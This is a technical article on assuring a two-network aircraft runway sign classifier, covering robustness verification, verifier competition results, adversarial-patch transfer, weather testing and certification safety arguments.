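ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. The network returns the class with the higher score, so its answer stays "mandatory" as long as the margin a − b is positive. For a sign with R = 0.8 and G = 0.3, the scores are 0.5 and 0.1, and the margin is 0.4.

With ε = 0.15, R can lie anywhere from 0.65 to 0.95 and G from 0.15 to 0.45. A verifier can look for the smallest possible margin in three ways, each more precise than the last:

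1. **Intervals.** R − G is at least 0.2, so a is at least 0.2. R + G − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.4, so b is at most 0.4. The margin is therefore at least −0.2, which proves nothing. The bound is loose because it uses the lowest R for a and the highest R for b, and no image has both.
2. **A sloping line.** Write z for R + G − 1. Between −0.2 and 0.4, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line ⅔(z + 0.2). The margin is therefore at least (R − G) − ⅔(R + G − 0.8). This is smallest at R = 0.65 and G = 0.45, where it is 0. The bound rules out a wrong answer but not a tie.
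3. **Splitting into cases.** If z is negative, b is 0 and the margin is at least 0.2. If z is positive, the margin is (R − G) − (R + G − 1) = 1 − 2G, which is at least 0.1. The margin is positive in both cases, so the proof succeeds.

| ε | Margin from intervals | From a sloping line | From splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 0.15 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.10 |

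The property is false at ε = 0.25. A sign with R = 0.8 and G = 0.55 scores 0.25 for mandatory and 0.35 for information, and the verifier can return these values as a counterexample.

Splitting gives exact answers, but each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative may double the number of cases. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools calculate linear bounds on graphics processors and split only where those bounds are too loose.

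### What a proof adds to the pair

If engineers prove that network 1 returns the correct class for every image in a neighbourhood, the assumption in the monitor's proof holds for those images. The monitor then passes no wrong class, whatever network 2 returns. If network 2 is wrong, the only effect is that the system gives no output for that image.

A proof for either network is enough. If engineers can prove network 1 correct in the region around each of 60% of the test images, and network 2 around each of 50%, the pair has this protection on at least 60% of them. The figure would be 80% if the two sets of images were independent, but it is probably lower because images that are hard for one network are often hard for the other.

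Engineers could also prove a weaker statement about the pair, that no image in the neighbourhood makes both networks return the same wrong class. This can be true even if neither network is robust, for example if one fails only when the image is brighter and the other only when it is darker. The verifier has to analyse both networks at once, which makes the problem larger. VNN-LIB 2.0, a specification language released in 2026, can describe properties that involve several networks, according to Ladner and colleagues.

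Several assumptions limit what these proofs mean in service:

- A person has to check the label at the centre, because local robustness does not show that it is correct.
- Both channels must receive an image from the same neighbourhood. Engineers should define it on the shared camera image, before each channel resizes or crops its copy.
- The verifier must be free of mistakes, and the network's code must behave like the exact arithmetic in the proof.
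- The result concerns the class. Two networks can agree on the right class while one of them misplaces the box.

The largest gap is between stored images and new ones. When the aircraft moves half a metre closer to a sign, pixels along the sign's edges can change from red to white. That change is far more than 5%, so the new image is outside the neighbourhood even though it looks almost the same to a person. Proofs around a thousand stored images therefore measure how sensitive the network is in typical situations, but do not guarantee its answer to the next image from the camera.

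### The Airbus runway object classifier

Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues applied this method to an Airbus prototype in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024). The images came from video that Airbus recorded on 400 flights over two years. The researchers cut out grey images, each centred on one object, and reduced them to 32 by 32 pixels. The network had about 8,000 ReLUs and four classes: aircraft, vehicle, person and "negative" (no object). It classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images (85.3%) correctly.

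For those 1,145 images, the researchers used a verifier called Marabou to check the networks against three kinds of disturbance. Noise changes each pixel independently by up to ε. Brightness adds the same number to every pixel. Contrast multiplies each pixel's distance from a fixed average value by the same factor.

| Disturbance | Images | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
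| Brightness, up to 0.5 | 1,097 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Contrast, up to 50% | 1,145 | 839 | 306 | 0 |
| Noise, up to 0.05 | 1,097 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| Noise, up to 0.1 | 1,097 | 14 | 829 | 254 |
| Noise up to 0.05 and brightness up to 0.1 | 1,097 | 194 | 371 | 532 |

The brightness and noise results exclude 48 images whose analysis exceeded the limit of 80 hours per image. A single verifier query could take up to six and a quarter hours.

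The network looks much more robust to brightness changes than to noise, but the noise test is much harder. A brightness change has one unknown, while noise on a 32-by-32 image has 1,024, and an adversary could choose each one separately. Random sensor noise would rarely produce the worst combination. The noise figures are therefore a better guide to robustness against deliberate manipulation than against the noise of an ordinary camera.

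The brightness proof covers only a uniform shift that keeps all the detail in the image, which is easier to handle than glare. In the published definition, a pixel of 0.7 with 0.5 added becomes 1.2. A real camera cannot record more than 1, so strong light turns different bright shades into the same white and destroys detail.

Elboher and colleagues saved much of the computing time by inferring some results from others. If the network is robust to a large disturbance, it is also robust to any smaller one of the same kind, and a counterexample for a small disturbance is also a counterexample for any larger one. For combinations of noise and brightness, the software follows the boundary between success and failure instead of checking every combination. It deduced 59% of the noise and brightness results and 62% of the contrast results without running the verifier.

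For a two-network system, noise of 0.05 would be the main concern. The verifier proved this classifier robust on 21% of the images. Even if a second network were proved robust on the same number of images, with no overlap, at least one of the two would be proved robust on only 43%. Airbus does not plan to use these networks in products and was developing more robust ones, based partly on this analysis.

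### How large a network verifiers can handle

Verifiers have improved considerably since then. The annual competition that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* had eight teams. The 2026 competition compared thirteen tools. Its winner, α,β-CROWN, had these results on image networks:

| Network | Properties | Proved | Counterexample found |
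|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, 138 million weights | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Simplified YOLOv2 | 72 | 66 | 0 |
| Two ResNets, 100 classes | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Three traffic-sign networks, up to 1.8 million weights | 45 | 0 | 36 |

A network's number of weights is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 properties allowed only one pixel to change, which leaves most of the network's internal values almost fixed. The traffic-sign networks were far smaller, and two of them were more than 95% accurate on German signs, but the verifier found a counterexample for 36 of the 45 properties and proved none. This shows that a small, accurate network can still lack robustness, though the result may not carry over to ordinary traffic-sign networks because the ones tested store most of their weights as +1 or −1 to save computing power.

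The simplified YOLOv2 is the network most similar to the runway system's first network. It takes images of 52 by 52 pixels and has a much smaller feature extractor than the original YOLOv2. The property requires that at least one box still reports the original object with enough confidence. Proving this gives useful evidence against missed signs, but it does not rule out errors on which both networks agree, because a second box with the wrong class could appear on the same sign. A proof for the monitor would also have to rule out any confident box with a wrong class.

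Special training can make networks easier to verify, but it usually reduces their accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained this way on the CIFAR-10 photographs, which show ten kinds of object. One network, trained for pixel changes of up to 2/255, classified 83.5% of the undisturbed images correctly, and the verifier proved it correct and robust to such changes on 66.0%. For a network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

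A team could use such a network as one channel and a more accurate network as the other. The monitor would then pass a correct output only when the provable network is also correct, so that network's accuracy limits the availability of the pair. An availability of at most 83.5% would miss the runway system's 95% target. Two sign classes are easier to tell apart than ten kinds of object, so the runway system might lose less accuracy, but a team would have to measure the loss.

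Verifiers are also sometimes wrong. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools returned at least one wrong result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. An unfinished new tool had 955 such cases, NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, and α,β-CROWN had one. The organisers can usually expose a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. On one set of 200 properties, ACT reported proofs of all 200 while α,β-CROWN proved 123. No tool found a counterexample for the other 77, so it is unknown whether ACT's proofs of them are sound. A project should therefore confirm important proofs with a second verifier that does not share the first one's code. Some researchers are developing verifiers whose proofs a small separate program can check.

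### Neighbourhoods that match the real world

Letting every pixel vary independently includes many images that no camera would produce and excludes many that one would. Some of the competition's tests use more realistic changes. One set checks whether a network still recognises an indoor object when the camera moves slightly. The best tools solved 99 of 100 cases, but the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second covers in two millionths of a second.

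Another set comes from an aircraft taxiing system. It places a network that generates camera images in front of the network that steers, so the verifier's inputs are four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading, and two values that represent changes in the surroundings. Nine tools settled all 60 properties. This covers real movement much better than pixel changes do, but only for images that the generator can produce, so the proof does not cover fog if the generator never learned to draw it.

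In the talk *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, Liu, an engineer at Collins Aerospace, makes the related point that a counterexample outside the operating domain has no meaning for certification. Engineers often describe the domain by the lowest and highest value of each input, which includes impossible combinations, such as summer ground temperatures at cruising altitude. Liu proposes using the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the recorded data, and reports that current verifiers can handle it for industrial aerospace networks.

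This probably suits sensor readings better than photographs, because averaging two temperature readings gives a plausible reading, while averaging two photographs gives an unrealistic double exposure. Much of the progress in aerospace has been on networks that do not process images. For example, Collins supplied the competition with networks that estimate the remaining life of a mechanical part, and seven tools settled all 62 properties.

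### From exact arithmetic to the code in the aircraft

Most network verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the aircraft's processor rounds after every operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of x / (1 + |x|), a function some networks use in place of ReLU. In exact arithmetic it never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 for x = 15 and about 0.93749994 for a slightly larger x. Such tiny errors can accumulate over the millions of steps a network performs, and the paper cites work showing that they can then invalidate proofs.

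Eight general software verifiers were also tested to see whether they could check network code directly. The test set contained 912 C programs, from single functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 weights. On average, the tools gave the right verdict on 11% of the programs and the wrong one on 3%. CBMC had the most correct verdicts, 371, but also 121 wrong ones. ESBMC had 162 correct and none wrong. Its 2025 version had 231 correct and ten wrong, and its 2026 version had only 114 correct, with none wrong. None of these tools could verify the code of a network as large as those in the runway system.

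A more practical approach is to verify the network in exact arithmetic but require a margin larger than the rounding error. If engineers can show that rounding never changes the difference between two scores by more than δ, they can use the verifier to prove a margin above δ instead of 0. The margin of 0.1 in the two-number example is far larger than any rounding error. A reliable δ is harder to find for a deep network because it depends on the order of operations and on the processor.

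Exchange formats for networks also do not fully specify how each operation works. Critical Software's *Dependable AI* (2026) describes a working group, whose members include Airbus and Thales, that is writing formal specifications for these operations. The group proves that low-level code follows the specifications and plans to offer the result as a reference for testing faster implementations. Both channels of a two-network system could use this reference, but a mistake in it would then affect both.

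### Checking single outputs during operation

Proofs about stored images do not cover the next image from the camera, so a team may also want to check each output as it arrives. In *DEM*, Katz, Levy and colleagues (2024) propose a statistical version of the robustness test. Their software creates 1,000 randomly disturbed copies of the incoming image and counts how many receive the same class as the original. It accepts the output if the count is above a threshold and otherwise flags the image for a person to check. Each class has its own threshold and disturbance size, chosen beforehand on examples.

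DEM relies on the fact that manipulated images often lie in small regions that the network misclassifies, so random changes tend to restore the right class. On two networks trained on CIFAR-10, DEM flagged 86% to 99% of manipulated images, depending on the class and network, while LID, an established method, flagged 30% to 57%. But DEM accepted 50% of genuine images in the worst class and 99% in the best, compared with 74% to 92% for LID. Katz and colleagues conclude that the results as a whole do not meet aerospace certification standards.

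The pair already loses nearly 5% of its outputs through disagreement, so losing genuine outputs as well would be a serious problem. The tests also left out every ordinary image that the networks misclassified, so the detection rates apply only to manipulated images. If low sun makes a red sign look yellow, all 1,000 copies may look yellow too. Even when every copy receives the same class, the 3/n rule implies only that fewer than about 0.3% of such random copies would receive a different one. A careful attacker might aim for an image whose neighbours are also misclassified.

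Certified control checks a network's answer against a human-written definition. Roßbach and Leuschel (2023), in *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, tested an early version on three German railway signs. One means stop and the other two allow the train to pass. All three show two similar shapes, and only the angle of the shapes differs: 0° for stop, 45° for "track free" and 90° for the third sign.

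A YOLOv8 network finds the sign and sends the checker a certificate containing the image, the class and the bounding box. The checker crops the image to the box, converts it to greyscale and finds the outlines of the shapes with conventional image processing. It accepts the class only if two outlines have similar areas and angles, do not overlap, and lie within 18° of the expected angle. A stop sign would have to appear tilted by at least 27° before its shapes could pass as "track free".

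| YOLOv8 version | False detections without checker | With checker | Signs found without checker | With checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 4,597 | 2 | 58% | 50% |
| Small | 3,545 | 3 | 61% | 52% |
| Medium | 5,944 | 0 | 52% | 47% |

The checker removed almost all false detections and took about 0.7 milliseconds per sign, but the researchers made the 28,283 test images by pasting a few pictures of signs into railway scenes and then adding noise, blur and other changes. Real signs that are bent, dirty or partly hidden would be a harder test. The checker also cannot recover a sign that the network has missed, and in 2023 Roßbach and Leuschel had not yet proved its code correct.

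A similar checker could address the most dangerous error that both networks in the runway system can make together. Before the monitor accepts "information", conventional code could check that most of the box is yellow and that the characters are dark. A red sign that low sun has turned nearly white would fail this test even if both networks classified it as an information sign. Some genuine yellow signs would fail too, which would reduce availability, so a team would have to account for this when setting the colour limits.

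### Images made to deceive

Attackers can deliberately cause a network to give wrong answers. An attacker who can alter the data between the camera and the network can change the whole image slightly, while one without that access can attach a printed pattern, called a patch, to an object in the scene. An attack transfers if it was made for one network but also works on another. Comparing the two networks' answers protects against attacks only to the extent that they don't transfer.

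Three studies have measured how well attacks transfer between object detectors. *AdvSerial* (2026) and *SwitchPatch* (2025) tested attacks in the physical scene, while *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) altered the images themselves.

| Study | Attack made for | Tested on | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AdvSerial* | YOLOv5 | YOLOv2 | 87% |
| *AdvSerial* | YOLO versions | Faster R-CNN | 4–30% |
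| *AdvSerial* | YOLO versions | D-DETR, a transformer | 16–62% |
| *AdvSerial* | D-DETR | YOLO versions | 74–75% |
| *SwitchPatch* | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | 50% |
| *SwitchPatch* | YOLOv3 | EfficientDet | 26% |
| *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks* | YOLOv8x | Faster R-CNN | 80% |
| *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks* | YOLOv8x | Swin Transformer | 74% |

The second row matters most for the runway system, which pairs YOLOv2 with Faster R-CNN. Patches made to hide pedestrians from YOLO detectors worked on Faster R-CNN at most 30% of the time. In the other cases Faster R-CNN still detected the person, so the monitor in a two-network system would report a disagreement whenever the patch had fooled YOLO. The attacker could still disable the sign reader near that sign, but the monitor's report would expose the problem.

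This protection is limited. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that attacks transfer strongly between YOLO detectors and Faster R-CNN in both directions. Better attack methods also transfer better. An older method reached 16% on the task where the 2024 method reached 74% to 84%. A low transfer rate measured today is therefore likely to rise as attacks improve.

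How often an attack transfers can also depend heavily on which network it was made for. In a pair made up of YOLO and a transformer, about three quarters of the patches made for the transformer also fooled YOLO, while the pair looks fairly safe against patches made for YOLO. An attacker can choose which network to target, so the pair should be judged by the higher rate. Replacing a convolutional network with a transformer may reduce joint failures on ordinary images but still leave the pair open to attack, so a team should measure the two effects separately.

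These rates count attacks that succeed on a single detector, mostly by hiding an object. Hiding a sign from both networks causes a joint miss, not a wrong class. For the monitor to pass a wrong class, the attack must make both networks report the same wrong class in overlapping boxes. That is usually harder than hiding an object, although having only two sign classes makes it easier.

### Disagreement as an alarm, and attackers who know both networks

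Researchers proposed using disagreement between networks to detect manipulated images long before the runway system. *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples* (2017) trained several networks together to give the right answer on clean images and to disagree on randomly disturbed ones. The ensemble rejected an image when the disagreement exceeded a limit. *Robust Deep Learning Ensemble against Deception* (2020) used a group of other networks to check the main network's answer.

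*Cross-Layer Strategic Ensemble Defense Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) chose the checking networks by how often they disagreed with one another. The most diverse group gave the best average protection against ten kinds of attack. But all ten attacks were designed to fool only the main network, which partly explains why the checking networks were harder to fool.

An attacker who knows both networks can search for one image that fools both. Different designs may make that search harder but do not rule out success. The attacker could also use any attack made for one network, so the transfer rates above are a lower limit on the attacker's success rate.

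Keeping the networks secret helps only a little. As *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) explains, attackers can train a substitute network and use it to develop their attacks. A substitute is easier to build if both channels started from public weights. Security testers should therefore have full access to both networks and the monitor, and should count three outcomes separately: both networks report the same wrong class, both miss the sign, or they disagree.

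Comparing two networks cannot fully solve this problem while both depend on one camera. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, proved for mobile phone networks that once an attacker controls too many of a monitor's measurements, the monitor cannot maintain both safety and availability. For a sign reader, a source outside the camera's view, such as an airport map combined with satellite positioning, would give the monitor evidence that a patch cannot change.

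A robustness proof also holds against an attacker who knows everything about the system, because it covers every image in the neighbourhood. Proving robustness for one of the two networks is enough. But a patch changes a few pixels by a large amount, so a proof for small changes across the whole image does not cover it. The engineers would have to let the pixels under the patch take any value and repeat the proof for every position. A patch of 6 by 6 pixels fits on a sign of 30 by 20 pixels in 25 × 15 = 375 positions. At 100 seconds per proof, one sign image would take more than ten hours, and the proofs would still not cover patches of other shapes or patches beside the sign.

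### Camera faults and weather that reach both channels

Weather and camera faults are far more common than attacks, and in the runway system they reach both networks through the same image. Elboher and colleagues list the camera's sensor and electronics, low light, and the surroundings as sources of noise. Engineers can reduce noise from the sensor and electronics by choosing and maintaining the camera carefully. Noise from low light and the surroundings is harder to predict, because light, weather and scenery can combine in so many ways.

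To find shared failures, a team should disturb the camera image before the software copies it to the two channels. Adding separate random noise to each copy would make the channels look more independent than they are.

| Disturbance | How to test it | Why both networks may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt or water on the lens | Put the same blurred spot in every image of an approach | The spot can cover the sign for several seconds |
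| Sensor noise and stuck pixels | Add random and fixed changes at several strengths | Both networks receive the same damaged pixels |
| Overexposure | Raise the brightness and cap every value at 1 | Red and yellow both fade towards white |
| Fog | Mix the image with the brightness of the fog | Colours and edges fade together |
| Rain and snow | Add streaks and flakes, then use real photographs | Both networks may rely on the edges they break up |
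| Frozen camera | Repeat one image with new image numbers | Both networks agree about a scene the aircraft has left |

Fog has a simple approximate formula. If x is a pixel in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog and c is the share of light that gets through, the camera records

cx + (1 − c)A

This is the same as the contrast change in the Airbus study, with A in place of the average pixel value, so a verifier can check a range of fog densities with a single unknown. At a distance d, c is about exp(−3d/V), where V is the visibility as usually defined. For a sign 16 metres away, c is about 0.62 when visibility is 100 metres and 0.38 when it is 50 metres.

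In the Airbus study, 942 of the 1,145 images were provably robust to contrast changes of up to 40%, which would include the first case, and 490 were provably robust to changes of up to 70%, which would include the second. These figures are only a rough guide to fog, because the study used a fairly dark average value and daytime fog is bright. Real fog also hides the background more than the sign, because the background is farther away. Engineers still need photographs taken in fog to check that the formula is good enough.

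For each disturbance, the team should increase the strength in steps and record how often the pair gives a correct output, an agreed error, a joint miss or an inhibited output. A pair with higher availability can be less safe. Suppose dense fog reduces one pair's valid outputs from 96% to 50% while its agreed errors stay at 35 per 100,000 images. A second pair keeps 90% of its outputs, but its agreed errors rise to 350 per 100,000. The first pair is safer because it withholds more answers when the images become unreliable. The team can also use the results to set the operating domain, for example by inhibiting all outputs below the visibility at which agreed errors or joint misses begin to rise.

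The team should also test disturbances in combination, as the Airbus study did with noise and brightness. Dirt on the lens may be harmless at noon but hide a sign when the sun is low, because the dirt scatters the light.

A frozen camera needs its own check, because neither network can detect it from a single image, and image numbers do not help if the camera's software gives each repeated image a new number. Sensor noise almost always makes consecutive genuine images differ in some pixels. Conventional code can therefore compare each image with the previous one and inhibit the output when they match exactly.

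## Building the safety argument for the whole system

A safety argument links proofs, tests and measurements to one claim about the aircraft. For RSC-SM, the claim could be that an aircraft is acceptably unlikely to taxi past a holding-position sign with neither clearance nor a warning. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) published reusable patterns for such arguments in AMLAS, a method for assuring machine-learning components in autonomous systems. AMLAS also includes a process for producing the evidence while engineers develop the component.

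For two networks and a comparing monitor, the argument needs four claims. A fact that would undermine a claim is called a defeater.

| Claim | Main evidence | Possible defeaters |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor follows its rule | Proof of the comparison code; timing measurements on the aircraft's processor | A case missing from the specification; a conversion layer that misreads box coordinates |
| Agreed errors and joint misses are rare enough in the operating domain | Results of both networks on the same representative, labelled images | Conditions missing from the images; wrong labels; retraining after the test |
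| Inhibiting the output leads to a safe state | Hazard assessment; stopping distances; trials with pilots | A pilot who does not notice the flag or has no time to act |
| No common cause defeats these claims together | Common mode analysis; disturbance tests; separate power, data and people | One condition that misleads both networks and also removes the fallback |

The claim about common causes is necessary because one condition can undermine several of the other claims at once. In fog, both networks may misread a sign, and the pilot, who is the fallback, may not see it either.

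A mistake in the shared class definitions, such as a stop sign listed as "information", is harder to notice because the people who label the test images repeat it. When both networks give the same wrong answer, the test counts it as correct, the monitor follows its rule, and the pilot gets no warning. Someone who did not write the definitions should therefore check them against the official rules for airport signs.

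### Setting a limit for agreed errors

Engineers can derive a limit for agreed errors from the hazard assessment. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, does this for an emergency braking system in which a neural network looks for "No Entry" signs. Pai considers only the system's cockpit alert, not automatic braking. An earlier assessment graded both loss and malfunction of the alert as minor, because the pilot remains responsible for seeing the signs. The limit for a minor failure is one in 1,000 flight hours. The assessment allots 4 in 10,000 flights to signs that the network misses. Because an average flight passes two "No Entry" signs, the component may in effect miss 2 signs in 10,000.

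RSC-SM is a DAL C function, so its failure is major, and the limit for a major failure is 100 times stricter. If engineers divided that limit in the same way, agreed errors and joint misses could together affect only 2 signs in a million. By the 3/n rule, showing this by testing alone would take 1.5 million independent approaches without either. Even if the runway system's 552 tagged images contained no joint failures, they would give a bound about 2,700 times too high.

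The error rate permitted per image depends on both the limit per sign and how long the causes of misses last. Pai's system collects the results from 12 images and confirms a sign if enough of them contain a detection, in any order. Suppose it needs six detections and may fail to confirm at most 2 signs in 10,000. If misses were independent from one image to the next, the network could miss the sign in 12% of images and still meet that limit. If the cause of a miss lasts for the whole approach, as dirt on the lens does, the network misses the sign in all 12 images, so the permitted rate is only 0.02% of images, 600 times lower.

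The limit also applies only to a particular operating domain. Pai points out that a network that has stopped learning always gives the same answer to the same input. Its failure probability therefore depends on how often the inputs it gets wrong occur:

P(failure) = Σ wrong(x) × P(x)

Here wrong(x) is 1 if the network's answer to input x is wrong and 0 otherwise, and P(x) is the chance of meeting that input. The same formula gives the rate of agreed errors if wrong(x) is 1 only when both networks make the same mistake. Suppose a pair makes an agreed error on 1 in 10,000 signs seen in low sun and never makes one in other conditions. At an airport where 2% of approaches to signs are in low sun, the rate is 2 in a million, which meets the limit. At an airport where 20% are in low sun, the rate is 20 in a million, ten times the limit.

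### When inhibiting the output is safe

When the system inhibits an output, the pilot must take over and needs time to do so. Pai's system must work at taxiing speeds of up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second. The assessment assumes that the pilot takes 3 seconds to react and that the aircraft can brake at 6 metres per second squared. The aircraft then travels 46 metres before the pilot brakes and another 20 metres while stopping. If a sign is first detectable at 85 metres, the network has 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, to confirm it.

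The runway system's data requirements cover only signs 10 to 16 metres away. With the same assumptions about reaction and braking, a pilot alerted at 16 metres could stop before the sign only from speeds below about 4.7 metres per second (9 knots), even if the system itself took no time. Automatic braking could stop the aircraft in the same distance from almost 14 metres per second. But the system does not brake when the monitor inhibits the output, so at ordinary taxiing speeds a flag that appears at 16 metres may be too late for the pilot to act on. The published data do not show whether the networks also work on more distant signs.

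The pilot must also be paying attention. RSC-SM is most useful when the pilot has overlooked a sign, which is also when the pilot is least likely to notice a message that the output is invalid. Suppose pilots without the system overlook one holding-position sign in 1,000, and the system has no valid output for 4% of signs. If pilots stay as careful with the system, one sign in 25,000 is both overlooked and inhibited. But if they start to rely on the warnings and overlook more than 2.5% of signs, more than one sign in 1,000 is both overlooked and inhibited, and the aircraft would be safer without the system. This calculation leaves out agreed errors and assumes that pilots' lapses and the networks' disagreements are unrelated, although fog makes both more likely.

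Simulator trials could provide evidence for this claim. The team would inhibit the output without warning on some approaches and measure how often pilots notice and how far the aircraft travels before they brake.

### The runway system's 23 objectives

Dmitriev and colleagues argue for DAL C objective by objective. They analysed 23 objectives that apply at DAL C but not at DAL D, taken from DO-178C and its model-based development supplement, DO-331. They left out objectives for source code, planning and configuration management, which they expect existing methods to meet. According to their summary, the project met 14 of the 23 directly, covered 4 by testing the network models instead of the final executable code, and justified 5 through the architecture.

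Counting the rows of their table gives a slightly different result:

| Basis in the table | Rows | What the objectives concern |
|---|---|---|
| Met directly | 14 | Requirements, network models, and the tests of those models |
| Covered at model level | 4 | Executable code and its tests |
| Justified by the architecture | 4 | Derived requirements, traceability and two kinds of test coverage |
| Left out of scope | 1 | Data and control coupling |

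The fifth objective in the summary is probably data and control coupling, which concerns how software components exchange data and trigger one another. The architecture does not appear in that row of the table. According to the table, conventional methods can satisfy the objective, but the case study did not include verification of the source code. The work on this objective is unfinished, whereas the other four have no known solution for a neural network.

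DO-178C has high-level requirements, which describe what the software has to do, and low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write the code from. In the runway project, the datasets act as high-level requirements and the trained networks as low-level ones. One of the four objectives is therefore to trace each network's weights back to the data requirements, which nobody knows how to do.

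Another problem concerns derived requirements, which do not trace to anything in the layer above. Engineers must report these to the people responsible for the safety assessment. Suppose YOLOv2 has learned to report any red rectangle at a certain height as a mandatory sign. In conventional software, a programmer would have written this rule, and a reviewer could ask why it was there. In a network, the rule is spread across many weights, so the engineers do not know it exists and cannot report it.

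The remaining two objectives concern test coverage. One requires tests to run every statement in the code, which a single image can do for a network. Dmitriev and colleagues did not claim full coverage on that basis because the figure would mean little. The other requires tests that cover the low-level requirements, but nobody can divide a network's weights into separate requirements to test. None of these four objectives applies at DAL D, so the single-network system did not need to meet them.

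The evidence for the 14 objectives met directly also varies in strength. Two require the software design to conform to standards, and the evidence for these is peer review of the network models. Reviewers can check a network's layers and settings, but not what its weights do. Five others rely on tests of the networks, so the quality of the test images limits the strength of their evidence.

Dmitriev and colleagues built a tool called DataTrace to check the images. It links each image to the data requirements it satisfies, which is a useful substitute for part of the missing traceability. In the published table, the four times of day account for all 552 images, but the four kinds of weather account for only 480, so 72 images seem to have no weather tag.

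Combining the requirements reveals a larger gap. Three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, three distances, three heights and three sideways positions make 1,296 combinations, and the 552 images can cover at most 43% of them. For example, each requirement could have plenty of images even if the set had none of Boston at dusk in snow from the longest distance. Not every combination needs an image, but the team should identify the dangerous ones and check those.

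### Whether dissimilarity can replace the missing evidence

Engineers use traceability and coverage to check whether software does anything it should not. With two dissimilar networks, unwanted behaviour in one matters less, because the other will usually disagree. The architecture can therefore substitute for the four objectives only if the networks rarely share unwanted behaviour.

There is a good argument that Dmitriev and colleagues have done enough. ARP4754A allows two independent DAL D programs to serve a DAL C function, and the four objectives do not apply to conventional DAL D programs either. Engineers normally cite how such programs were built as evidence that they are independent, without measuring how often they fail together. By that standard, two DAL D networks are no worse documented than two DAL D programs.

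Networks make mistakes much more often than conventional programs. The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed on about 0.07% of cases on average. If the errors of two such programs had a correlation of 0.3, both would fail on about 0.02% of cases. Two networks that are each wrong on 2% of images, with the same correlation, would both fail on about 0.6%. A slightly wrong assumption of independence may be tolerable for programs that almost never fail, but not for networks that fail regularly.

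Dmitriev and colleagues support dissimilarity with only one measurement, the spread of the overlaps between the two networks' boxes. But two copies of one network trained from different random weights would also draw slightly different boxes, and they might still miss nearly all the same signs.

Dmitriev and colleagues could have counted the joint failures with little extra work, because they had already run both networks on the FlightGear test images to obtain the overlaps. A few hundred images would not support a limit of 2 in a million, but they could reveal a serious problem, such as both networks missing most signs in snow. The images on which only one network fails are also useful, because they can reveal the kind of unwanted behaviour that traceability should find, such as a tendency to report red rectangles. Engineers can then pass it on to the safety assessment.

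Dissimilarity is therefore a reason to accept less evidence about each network, but evidence about the pair is still needed. Without a count of the inputs on which both networks fail, the case for meeting the four objectives depends only on how the networks were built, and the experiments on other image tasks give little reason to think that is enough.

### A second channel that might be perfect

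A different kind of second channel would support a much stronger argument. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) considers a system in which either of two channels can bring about a safe state. Channel A is complex and certainly has faults, so engineers can claim only that it fails rarely. Channel B is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may have no faults.

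Let p be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand (an occasion when the system has to act). Let q be the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that at least one possible demand would make it fail. The system fails only if both channels fail. A perfect B never fails, so

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p × q

The inequality is conservative because it assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A fails. The multiplication is valid because B either has a fault or does not, and this does not change from one demand to the next.

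Suppose A misses one holding-position sign in 1,000, and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect. The probability that both fail on a given sign is then at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. Multiplying two failure rates would not give a valid bound. If B instead failed on 1% of signs, those could include every sign that A misses, and both channels would then fail on one sign in 1,000.

This could greatly reduce testing. If A fails on one sign in 1,000, engineers need a q of 0.2% to reach the earlier limit of 2 in a million. By the 3/n rule, they can support the figure for A with about 3,000 error-free approaches instead of 1.5 million. But they must also justify 99.8% confidence that B is perfect, and no amount of ordinary testing can show that directly. They have to rely on proof, review and experience with similar designs, and people may disagree about how much confidence those justify.

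The calculation also treats p and q as known, but an engineer is unsure of both, and the uncertainties may be linked. Suppose the engineer thinks it equally likely that the team understood the requirements well or badly. If it understood them well, p is 0.0001 and q is 0.1%. If not, p is 0.0019 and q is 1.9%. The averages are still 0.001 and 1%, but the average of the products is 1.8 in 100,000, almost twice the earlier result. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) returned to how to keep such calculations cautious in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extended the approach in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* to a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose failure rate is too small to make much practical difference.

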